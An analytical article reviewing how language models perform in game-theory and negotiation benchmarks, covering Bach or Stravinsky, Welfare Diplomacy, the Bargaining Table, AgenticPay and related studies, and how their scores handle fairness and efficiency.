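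When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, or from the third if the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. When they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns from the fifth round.

In the ordinary version, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it could not reason before answering. Its failure may therefore be due more to the answer format than to a settled preference for its own concert. Many newer models reason before answering by default, so this result is weak evidence of how they would play.

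Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game with GPT-4, which was either prompted as usual or told to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In Bach or Stravinsky, people chose the same option as GPT-4 more often when it predicted first, and they earned significantly more. The instruction made much less difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's scores hardly changed.

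The alternating program is a limited test of bargaining because, like the bots in Melting Pot, it follows a fixed plan. GPT-4 only had to notice the plan and adapt to it.

### Twenty-five newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 38 games include Bach or Stravinsky with the same payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, and one of its fixed opponents again takes turns. This time, the models could reason before answering.

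In the ten cooperation games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between versions, the share fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. The models differed much less in the six coordination games, where they matched their partners in 62% to 85% of rounds. The paper concludes that models have converged on coordination but diverged on cooperation.

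That conclusion may not hold for Bach or Stravinsky, because the coordination score combines six games and only two are versions of it. In three others, two Stag Hunts and a game of finding a focal point, the players have no reason to disagree about which match is best. The sixth is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. Good players should match only half of the time in that game, so a higher rate isn't better.

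Bach or Stravinsky accounts for two of the six games, so it makes up a third of the score if all six count equally. Two models that behaved identically in the other four games but differed by 69 percentage points in Bach or Stravinsky would then differ by 23 points overall, which is the whole range the study found. The published averages therefore can't show whether newer models have learned to take turns.

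The study doesn't report how cooperation scores correlate with coordination scores either. It describes cooperativeness as unrelated to bargaining demands, because average demands stayed between 32% and 51% of the sum at stake whatever the model's cooperation rate. But these demands come from games between models, and the models that cooperated about 70% of the time never played other models. The paper reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded 32% to 41% in one bargaining game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. This suggests that cooperative models may demand less.

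In that game, both players demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. Each gets what they demanded if the demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Two players who each demand 32 avoid a conflict but leave 36 tokens unclaimed. A low demand is a sign of caution or generosity, not necessarily of skill at dividing gains.

GT-HarmBench has more direct evidence on whether the two abilities go together. The rank correlation between its Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky scores was almost exactly zero.

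Only 16 of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, with five trials for each pairing. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. In Bach or Stravinsky, the three fixed strategies were to always choose the first option, always choose the second, or alternate. A model that always chose its preferred option would match one of them every time, another never and the third half the time, for an average of 50%. A model that adapted could come close to 100%. These trials can therefore show whether a model adapts to a fixed strategy, but not how two frontier models would settle a conflict with each other.

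The cooperation scores are also hard to compare because the models had different partners. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39.8%, played against GPT-5 Nano and other models that almost always defect, while the larger Claude models did not. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less against such partners. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Haiku 4.5 and the larger models, because after a partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only about 68%.

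The final round is one reason why behaviour in the two kinds of game can differ. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round of the cooperation games and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, a player gains by defecting at the end, and anticipating this can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds. Turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky does not have this problem, because a player whose turn it is to give way in the last round gets 7 by doing so and nothing by refusing. Turn-taking is an equilibrium even if everyone knows when the game will end, so the calculation that leads Gemini 3 Pro to defect in the cooperation games gives it no reason to stop taking turns.

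### When the players can send messages

In theory, messages help more in Bach or Stravinsky than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player announces Bach and the other believes it, both do best by going to Bach. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, a promise to cooperate is hard to believe.

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that runs games between language models from a file of settings, such as the payoffs, the language of the prompt and the players' personalities. At first, the agents played without exchanging messages. Their follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), let each agent send one message per round before choosing. The agents were copies of either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, instructed to be cooperative or selfish. They played one-round and ten-round games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

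The results went against the theory. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication promoted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but reduced matching in Bach or Stravinsky. However, their conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma fits Llama better than GPT-4o. With messages, Llama did better in Arabic and in most of the English games but worse in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o did slightly worse in all three languages.

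In ten-round games of Bach or Stravinsky, GPT-4o almost never matched at first. It reached a moderate match rate by the end without messages, but with them it improved only a little and matched less often overall. Llama improved modestly without messages and declined slightly with them, although in Vietnamese it earned at least as much with messages as without. The margins of error are wide, partly because the researchers ran only a third as many games of Bach or Stravinsky as of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

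The safest conclusion is that a chance to talk did not reliably help these two models agree on a concert. One possible reason is that each agent used its only message to announce its own favourite, which left no chance to negotiate further. The study measured message length and common words, but not whether the two agents proposed the same concert or kept to their proposals. Some benchmarks of open-ended negotiation give agents many more messages to reach a deal.

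### Equal turns and unequal payoffs

Akata and colleagues' close study of GPT-4, the April 2026 study and the communication study all used the same symmetric payoffs, 10 and 7. In a symmetric game, taking turns or tossing a shared coin is an obvious fair solution, and with these payoffs it gives each player 8.5 per round on average.

The players still have to work out whose favourite comes first. If both start with their own favourite and switch after every round, they never choose the same option. But they can choose at random until they match, which wastes one round on average, and then alternate. A pair that fails at this game fails because of poor coordination or stubbornness, not because it faces a difficult question about fairness.

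Unequal payoffs can make it a difficult question. Suppose Bach is worth 20 to the row player instead of 10, and everything else stays the same. A match at Bach now pays (20, 7) and a match at Stravinsky pays (7, 10). If the players always match and spend a share p of the rounds at Bach, they average 7 + 13p and 10 − 3p. These are the shares that the four welfare functions select, with equal turns for comparison:

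| Rule | Rounds at Bach | Row player's average | Column player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 100% | 20 | 7 |
| Nash product | 100% | 20 | 7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68% | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| *Equal turns* | 50% | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Gain of the worst-off player | 19% | 9.4 | 9.4 |

None of the four rules selects equal turns. Alternating may still be a good compromise, since it is simple and both players do far better than with no agreement. But the row player could reasonably object to giving up 13 points in each Stravinsky round so that the column player can gain 3. The column player could reply that the row player already gets more.

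Repetition no longer settles the dispute, because the players can disagree about how many turns each should have. If the row player follows the total-payoff rule and always picks Bach, while the column player follows the worst-off rule and picks Bach in two rounds out of ten, they match only in those two rounds. The row player then earns 40 points in total and the column player 14, compared with 135 and 85 if they took equal turns. The players can also disagree about the odds of a shared coin.

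Some of the 144 games that Akata and colleagues began with have unequal payoffs of this kind, but the results are averages over whole families of games, so they don't show whether a model had more trouble when the fair division was unclear.

### The Bargaining Table

The Bargaining Table has many more possible agreements than Bach or Stravinsky. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from earlier experiments with people. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and disks of different values lie on other squares. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

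Each disk is therefore a small game of Bach or Stravinsky. For a disk worth v, agreeing on blue pays (v, 0), agreeing on orange pays (0, v), and disagreeing costs each player 0.2v. Suppose there are two disks. One is worth 10 and lies near blue's square, and the other is worth 5 and lies near orange's. These are the payoffs, with blue's first:

| Blue's assignment ↓ / Orange's assignment → | Both to blue | Each to the nearest | Each to the farthest | Both to orange |
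|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both to blue** | **15, 0** | 9, −1 | 3, −2 | −3, −3 |
| **Each to the nearest** | 9, −1 | **10, 5** | −3, −3 | −2, 3 |
| **Each to the farthest** | 3, −2 | −3, −3 | **5, 10** | −1, 9 |
| **Both to orange** | −3, −3 | −2, 3 | −1, 9 | **0, 15** |

The four outcomes in bold are the equilibria. A player who changes an assignment that both agree on turns it into a dispute, and so gets a penalty instead of the disk's value or zero. An outcome with a disputed disk is never an equilibrium, because either player can end the dispute by adopting the other's assignment. Each disk can go to either player, so k disks give 2ᵏ equilibria in which the players don't randomise. (The paper puts the total number of joint strategies at 2ᵏ⁺¹, but it is 4ᵏ, which makes 16 for two disks.)

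The total payoff is 15 in all four equilibria, so the total-payoff rule doesn't distinguish between them. The worst-off rule excludes the two extreme divisions but ranks (10, 5) and (5, 10) equally. Something besides the payoffs has to break the tie, and distance is the obvious candidate. "Each disk goes to the nearest player" is a focal point, although it favours blue here. If both disks lay near blue's square, blue would get everything under the same rule, and orange would have good reason to reject it.

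In the sample board that Aharon and colleagues include with their prompts, the focal point is also the fair split. The five disks are worth 12 in total, and the nearest-player rule gives each player 6. The board has 32 equilibria, but this one is both easy to describe and equal, much like mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### GPT-oss and recorded human players

Aharon and colleagues mainly tested GPT-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They combined the models' choices with choices that university students had made on the same ten boards in a 2020 study. For comparison, they used a "greedy" program that assigns every disk to itself and a "cooperative" program that assigns each disk to the nearest player. These are the total payoffs over the ten boards:

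| Blue | Orange | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | Human | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Human | GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Cooperative | Human | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Human | Cooperative | 38.5 | 37.3 | 75.7 |
| Greedy | Human | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Human | Greedy | −10.6 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

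Two greedy players dispute every disk and each lose 20% of its value. Since they lose 20.8 each, the disks must be worth 104 in total, which is also what a pair would earn together by agreeing on everything. If a pair disputes a share c of the total value, its payoffs sum to 104 × (1 − 1.4c), because neither player gets the disputed disks and each loses 20% of their value. Two humans disputed about 36% of the value, and GPT-oss and a human about 30%. With the simple nearest-player program, the disputed share was lower than with GPT-oss, at 26% when the program played blue and 19% when it played orange.

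GPT-oss was therefore a better partner for these students than they were for one another, but it was much worse than the greedy program at getting disks for itself. A benchmark that scored agents by their own payoff would rank the greedy program above GPT-oss, even though the greedy program left its human partners with negative payoffs. The recordings can't respond to greed, but a live opponent might start claiming everything too, which would leave both at −20.8.

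Playing as blue with the basic prompt, both sizes of GPT-oss earned about 28.5. But the human partner's payoff rose from 18.8 with the smaller model to 32.0 with the larger one. Looking only at the model's own payoff would have missed this improvement. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff changed little, and it earned slightly less, 27.3. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably improve either player's payoff.

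These results come from pairing models with people, so they don't show whether two models from different developers would assign each disk to the same player. Distance helps only if both players use it to decide. In another part of the study, Aharon and colleagues found that people and models often respond to different cues, even in pure coordination games. When asked to match a partner's choice of prize, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate". When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

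## Welfare Diplomacy: a benchmark with bargaining scored in self-play

Players at the Bargaining Table divide disks without communicating, but in Diplomacy, a 1959 board game, seven players fight over a map of Europe and can negotiate in private before each move. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) adapted it into *Welfare Diplomacy*, a cooperation benchmark for language models. They wanted a game that contains bargaining problems, lets all players gain by working together, and rewards cooperation more than betrayal. In their main experiments, however, all seven players were copies of a single model.

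### Points for disbanding armies

The Diplomacy map has 34 supply centres. The seven powers own 22 of them at the start, and the other 12 are neutral. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and the first player to hold 18 centres wins. Some of the players can bargain over an alliance, but no deal benefits all seven, because when one player wins, the other six lose.

Mukobi and colleagues made three changes to Diplomacy. Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of centres it holds minus the number of its armies and fleets. The game ends after a fixed number of years, ten in most of the experiments. Nobody wins, because each player's goal is to collect as many points as possible.

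A power with five centres and five armies therefore earns nothing that year. It earns 3 points if it disbands three armies and 5 if it disbands them all, but its neighbours can then capture its undefended centres if they have kept their armies. All seven powers do well if they disarm together.

The language model agents captured far fewer centres from one another under these rules than under the standard ones. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it includes the advice that a player with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some of its forces. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that reuses the game and its prompt, prints the full wording.

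### One province, two neighbours

Mukobi and colleagues analysed a much smaller board to show that the new rules can produce bargaining problems. They began with six players, each with one army in a home centre. Each home centre borders one neutral centre, and the six neutral centres all border one another.

Suppose every player takes its neutral centre in the first year. Each then has two centres and one army, and earns 1 point a year, or 2 once it disbands the army. In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if all disband in the first winter and 11 if all wait until the last. Disbanding together is an equilibrium in any year except the third from last (Theorem 1). A player who rearms in the second-to-last winter gives up a point and can seize one undefended centre in the final year, so it only breaks even. If it rearms earlier, the others usually have time to rebuild their armies and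 take its centres.

This board has many equilibria but no bargaining problem, because everyone prefers to disarm as early as possible. The second board adds a seventh player, whose home borders a neutral centre that already has a neighbour. Call these two neighbours A and B. Under one plan, A takes the shared centre, B stays at home, the other five take their own neutral centres, and everyone disbands in the first winter. The other plan swaps A and B. These are the two neighbours' points per year:

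| What happens to the shared centre | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A takes it | 2 | 1 |
| B takes it | 1 | 2 |
| Neither takes it, and both disband | 1 | 1 |
| Both keep trying to enter it | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two armies block each other, so each player has one centre and one army and earns nothing.

According to Theorem 2, both plans are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and each neighbour prefers the plan that gives it the centre. The plans are Pareto-optimal because the board has 13 centres, which limits the players to a combined 13 points a year, and both plans reach that total.

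The plans are stable because the other players would punish anyone who broke them. If A gets the centre, for example, B could keep its army through the first winter and seize the centre the next year. B would lose a point in the first year and regain it in the second, but the other players would then take B's centres. The proof excludes three-year games, in which a player could grab centres too late for the others to respond. It also relies on threats that players might not carry out, since the punishers would lose points by rearming too. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the first board, and the second uses the same kind of punishment.

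A and B are interchangeable, as in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, so they can't reasonably disagree about what is fair. A shared coin toss would give each an average of 15 points over ten years. A could also hand the centre to B halfway through. B would build an army in the fifth winter, move in and disband it a year later, losing one point and finishing with 14 to A's 15. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a handover would be stable.

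Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that bargaining problems are likely on the full map because the powers can divide the neutral centres in many ways. Their example is the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy could all claim some of Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. The powers also have unequal positions on the full map. Diplomacy players who commented on the rules, without having tried them, expected Austria and Germany to be at a disadvantage. This makes normative disagreement more plausible than on the small board, because one agent might think an exposed power deserves extra centres while another might favour an equal split.

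### A score that barely registers the division

Mukobi and colleagues base their main score on the Nash rule. They set the disagreement point to zero, divide each power's points by the number of years, multiply the seven results and take the seventh root.

On the small board, this score is 1.81 whether A or B gets the shared centre. It falls to 1.64 if neither takes it, and to zero if the two block each other for the whole game. The score is therefore lower when the players fail to agree, but it doesn't show which player gave way when they do agree.

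The same is nearly true of the full map. The 34 centres don't divide evenly among seven powers. To find the highest possible score, Mukobi and colleagues programmed Italy to take four centres and every other power to take five, and then had them all disarm in the first winter. This gives a score of 4.84. The score would be the same if a different power took four. It would fall only to 4.81 if Turkey gave one of its five centres to Austria, and to 4.69 if Turkey lost that centre and nobody claimed it.

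Mukobi and colleagues tested six models from 2023 in five games each. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 outscored players that moved at random, so a score above zero is not in itself evidence of cooperation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily disarmed, whereas Llama 2 captured no neutral centres and alternated between disbanding and rebuilding units. Allowing more rounds of messages raised the score.

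### How copies of GPT-4 divided the map

Mukobi and colleagues read through five of GPT-4's games and found "minimal" negotiation over the neutral centres, so its high score is weaker evidence of bargaining ability than it would be if GPT-4 had reached it by negotiating over them. In one exchange, Austria announced that it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it also wanted Bulgaria, and Austria immediately gave it up.

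A habit of yielding when challenged works well between copies, as long as one of them speaks up first. The self-play result shows that GPT-4 can cooperate with itself, but not what would happen if Turkey were played by a different model that also claimed Serbia, or if each player expected the other to yield.

Self-play also doesn't prove that the habit was specific to GPT-4. Bulgaria borders Turkey's home territory but not Austria's, so Austria may have followed something like the nearest-player rule from the Bargaining Table. Other models might do the same, since they were also trained on text about the game. Rumania would be a harder test, because it borders home centres of both Austria and Russia, much like the shared centre on the small board.

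Mixed-model games would not be enough if researchers kept only the original score because, as in GT-HarmBench, a model that always insists can score well when it plays with one that always yields. To detect this, researchers would have to rotate the models through the powers and report which model got the disputed centres.

### Exploiters

Mukobi and colleagues did test the models with one kind of unfamiliar partner. They replaced one or two of the seven players with "exploiters", which begin by playing as GPT-4. An exploiter switches to a program trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy after three years, or sooner if the other players are down to ten units in total. Once it has more than ten centres, or two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points.

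They measured exploitability as

E = max over C of [min over i in C of (uᵢ(exploiting) − uᵢ(self-play))]

where C is a set of one or two powers and uᵢ is the points that power i earns per year. With one exploiter, this is the most that any of the five powers tested gained by exploiting the others. With two, it is the gain of the less successful partner in the best pair.

A single exploiter could benefit by harming the other players. Adding a second reduced the measured gain, because the two had to share what they conquered. The GPT-4 players often disarmed while a neighbour was attacking and kept describing the attacker as peaceful. In one game, Turkey lost every centre to Russia and still judged its strategy a success. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game for each set of exploiters and reported the largest gain, so luck may have inflated the figures. Still, the game transcripts leave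 little doubt that the agents were easy to exploit.

The exploitability score tests whether agents can defend an agreement, which is a different skill from choosing one. The exploiter has no rival idea of a fair division; it makes peace and then breaks it. In the GPT-4 games, the exploiter was also GPT-4 during the opening, when players usually divide the neutral centres, so copies of one model still made that division. When the other six players were Claude 2.0 or Llama 2, the opening did involve different models, but the score covers only what the exploiter gained by the end.

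The same formula could measure a bargaining weakness if researchers used an exploiter that keeps every promise but never gives up a disputed neutral centre. Mukobi and colleagues recognise the wider gap and list play against a range of agents as future work.

### Diplomacy benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most later studies that use Diplomacy mix models. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, let small language models with no special training for the game finish a full game with messages. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model to play without messages. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) includes Diplomacy in a wider test of planning and social reasoning. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used the welfare rules to study translation errors.

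| Study | Rules | Players | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Welfare | Tested model against built-in programs or GPT-4o Mini | Own points, centres, alliances, betrayals |
| Mohammed and colleagues | Welfare | Seven copies of Gemma 4 31B | Average and Nash welfare, failed orders, conflicts |
| Duffy and colleagues | Standard | Tested model as France against six copies of Devstral-Small | Survival, centres, speed of victory |
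| *DipLLM* | Standard, no messages | One agent against six copies of another | Wins and centres |
| *SPIN-Bench* | Standard | Different models on one board | Centres and regions held |

None of these studies measured how different models divide mutual gains. Tang and colleagues come closest because they combine the welfare rules with unfamiliar opponents. But they score each player's own results, not the group's, and merge these scores with results from other games into broad categories such as "team collaboration".

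In standard Diplomacy, a good relationship can lower a model's score. Duffy and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 with Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65, a gap that could easily be due to chance, although other powers viewed o3 much more favourably than Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from friendly powers. Every, the media company that launched the AI Diplomacy project, similarly described Claude as often preferring peace to victory. Under the welfare rules, the same restraint might have raised o3's and Claude's scores.

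A mixed-model result may also depend as much on the prompt as on the models. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand aggressive play, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that aggressive prompting also turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one.

Mohammed and colleagues kept self-play but disrupted communication between the copies. Four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and one of five translation models translated messages between the two groups. Nash welfare was higher with meaningful messages than with random messages or none. Translating the messages changed the number of failed orders and conflicts more than it changed welfare, and a standard measure of translation quality predicted all three poorly.

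In 46 cases, a translator turned "disarmament" into "armament". Across 75 games, this error had a correlation of 0.34 with conflicts but only −0.03 with Nash welfare. The near-zero correlation with welfare is weak evidence because the errors were rare. It would make sense, though, if copies of one model tend to disarm anyway and need messages more for reassurance than for settling exact terms.

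## Negotiation benchmarks with a surplus to divide

The GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy scored well with very little negotiation. Several benchmarks from 2026 make negotiation harder to avoid, because the players lose money, points or time until they agree on terms. The surplus is the total amount the parties gain from a deal compared with no deal.

### Three measures of one deal

Suppose a desk is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60 to supply. Express delivery is worth another $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. A deal with express delivery produces a surplus of $60, the largest possible.

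| Outcome | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Efficiency | Smaller share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery for $80 | $20 | $20 | 67% | 50% |
| Express delivery for $100 | $30 | $30 | 100% | 50% |
| Express delivery for $125 | $5 | $55 | 100% | 8% |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0% | – |

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, so the first three outcomes count equally. Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise, and it is the same for the $125 and $100 deals. A simple measure of fairness, the smaller of the two parties' shares, is instead the same for the $80 and $100 deals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the agreement, the efficient outcome and the equal outcome, so a benchmark built on that game can't measure agreement, efficiency and fairness separately.

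In the sale of a desk, the price affects only how the surplus is split, as in Concordia's Haggling game, while the delivery terms affect the size of the surplus. Two negotiators who discuss only the price can split their gains evenly and still miss a third of the available surplus.

### AgenticPay

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents the AgenticPay benchmark, which has 160 tasks involving online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as lease length or return policy. Each agent knows only its own values for these terms and is told to keep them confidential. To reach a deal, both sides must propose the same contract within 20 rounds. The same model plays the buyers and the sellers.

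Few negotiations ran out of time (0.6% to 8.2%, depending on the model), but the agreed contracts realised on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the maximum in 21.2% of its deals, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Just over 8% of each model's deals were this efficient and also fair, meaning that they split the gains reasonably evenly. More than half of GPT-5.4's efficient deals were therefore fair, compared with about 40% of Claude's. The fairness test is lenient, since an efficient deal passes even if one side gets 72% of the gains.

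For some models, even low timeout rates are misleading. InternVL3-38B, an open model, timed out in 8.2% of tasks. Its agreed contracts realised 57% of the surplus on average, but the average falls to 29% if failures and deals that leave one side with a loss count as zero. This suggests that only about half of its tasks ended in a deal that benefited both sides.

The low efficiency may have causes other than poor bargaining. Three quarters of the tasks have several buyers or several sellers, and Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the best one that any pair could have made. Two agents can negotiate perfectly and still score below the maximum because one of them had a better match elsewhere. The agents also have to find good trades while hiding what they value. If the buyer of the desk never reveals that speed matters, the seller has little reason to offer express delivery.

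Disagreement about fairness is probably a smaller factor. Changing the price transfers gains from one side to the other dollar for dollar, so the worst-off, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select an equal split of the largest surplus, which also satisfies the total-payoff rule. This is a bargaining problem because the two sides want different prices, but agents that knew each other's values would have an obvious fair deal, as in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

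AgenticPay's main score for a valid deal combines efficiency, fairness and speed:

score = 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × (20 + 320 × r₁ × r₂)

Here t is the round in which the agents agree, and r₁ and r₂ are the two sides' gains as fractions of the largest possible surplus. An immediate deal on the desk would score 56 at $80, 100 at $100 and 44 at $125, so the even deal at $80, which wastes some of the surplus, beats the efficient but lopsided deal at $125. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 42.3. GPT-5.4 averaged 35.6 and Claude 34.8, but Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on the Nash product, the total and the smaller of the two gains. GPT-5.4 and Claude are best regarded as tied, because the gap between their main scores is no larger than the variation between runs.

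### Mixed pairs that did better than copies

LOLA and amTFT agents did worse in Bach or Stravinsky when their partners came from other training runs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini did better together than either model did with a copy of itself, which is evidence against expecting the same of language models.

Two agents buy materials such as wood, stone and gold from a shared supply to complete private projects. They each send up to five messages and then place their orders at the same time. If the orders exceed the supply of any material, neither agent earns anything that round. Each game has four rounds. The games differ in how much the agents' goals conflict, which is set by the ratio of the best joint total to the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole supply to itself. The ratio is about 0.5 in the most competitive setting and 1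 when the agents' goals are fully compatible.

In one of the competitive scenarios, there are ten units of stone, and each agent's best project earns 9 points from every three units, so there is enough stone for three runs. If one agent does all three runs, it earns 27 points and the other earns 2 from lesser projects. The total of 29 is the highest possible, and it is the same whichever agent gets the stone. Each round is therefore much like a symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, and the agents could average 14.5 points each by taking turns.

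The models rarely took turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher reward passed from one agent to the other in 16.3% of consecutive rounds, and it alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games. (These figures include games with little or no conflict, where there is less reason to take turns.)

These are the results in the most competitive setting, from 40 games per pair. The third column, which leaves out the rounds where orders exceeded supply, follows from the first two:

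| Pair | Rounds with excess orders | Efficiency | Efficiency in other rounds | Rounds at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 88% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 93% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 89% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 89% | 31.9% |
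| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 90% | 21.9% |

Sonnet paired with GPT-5 Mini did better than pairs of copies because it placed excess orders less often, not because it found better deals. In rounds without excess orders, every pair realised about 90% of the best total, and GPT-5 Mini reached the joint optimum slightly more often with itself than with Sonnet.

Communication alone doesn't explain the mixed pairs' advantage, because copies could send just as many messages. Messages did matter a great deal overall, since copies of the three models averaged 63.2% efficiency in this setting with them and 18.0% without. The researchers ran the version without messages only in self-play, so it is unclear whether mixed pairs would still have an advantage there.

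The paper suggests that diversity helps when goals conflict. That would fit GT-HarmBench, where two different models matched more often in Bach or Stravinsky because one usually insisted and the other gave way. Sonnet accepted 44% of its partners' explicit proposals and GPT-5 Mini 21%, so perhaps GPT-5 Mini tended to lead and Sonnet to follow. However, Sonnet did no better with Qwen than with itself, so pairing different models isn't enough. The joint totals don't show which model gave way.

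The result is also compatible with the earlier experiments because partners in those experiments were more familiar with each other. A LOLA agent in self-play had adapted to its partner over a whole training run, whereas two copies of Sonnet are similar but have never practised this game together. The study tested familiarity more directly by erasing one agent's memory after every round in half of the games, so that it faced its partner as a stranger. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen then reached the joint optimum less often, by 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points, so familiarity did help those two models, but Sonnet reached it slightly more often.

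The design of the game also affects the results. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen reached 87.4%, less than the 94.0% GPT-5 Mini reached with itself. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini kept a small lead, at 97.9%. The scenario generator also gives both agents the same maximum reward and ensures that the joint optimum can favour either one. These balanced stakes give the agents little chance to disagree about what is fair, so the study can't show how mixed pairs would handle such disagreements.

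Many failures had little to do with the division. According to a language model's labels of the transcripts, an agent abandoned a public commitment in 41.7% of the rounds with excess orders. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then ignored it when working out its own order. When the researchers showed GPT-5 Mini and Qwen each other's projects in full, their efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3% across all settings, but they did not reach the joint optimum more often. They tended to stick to an early plan even when it wasn't the best one.

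This study measures efficiency by total payoff, which affects what counts as a failure. In the scenario with the stone, the agents could divide the three runs two to one and earn 18 and 9. Within a single round, the worst-off and Nash rules both rank this above 27 and 2, but the benchmark counts it as a missed optimum because the total is 27 instead of 29. The paper also lists habitually splitting materials equally as a failure mode. That criticism is sometimes justified under any rule. If each agent takes five units of stone, they earn 9 and 13, whereas taking three and seven would earn 9 and 18.

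### Two fair agents on a shared road

In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents divide a road, one for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers. Each publicly claims a share. They reach a deal once their claims add up to no more than the whole road, and each side then gets what it claimed. Each additional round reduces the value of the result by 10%. After five rounds without a deal, each side gets a share in proportion to its traffic.

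Both agents were copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B. An "aggressive" agent had instructions to get as much of the road as possible, and a "fair" agent to reach a division that was fair to both sides. Each combination played 135 trials with different amounts of traffic:

| Agents | Agreement rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
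| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

Fair pairs often left part of the road unclaimed. Only 72.59% of their trials ended in a deal that used more than 80% of the road, the study's threshold for efficiency. Aggressive pairs passed that threshold in 42 of their 43 deals, but those 42 deals made up just 31% of their trials because the pairs rarely agreed.

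However, a deal wasn't always better than no deal. In one trial with two aggressive agents, the self-driving cars made up seven ninths of the traffic, so their agent would get 78% of the road if the talks failed. In the final round it claimed only 65%, but the other agent claimed 50%, so the talks failed and the self-driving side got more than it had asked for. A score based on the agreement rate would count this as a failure for both sides.

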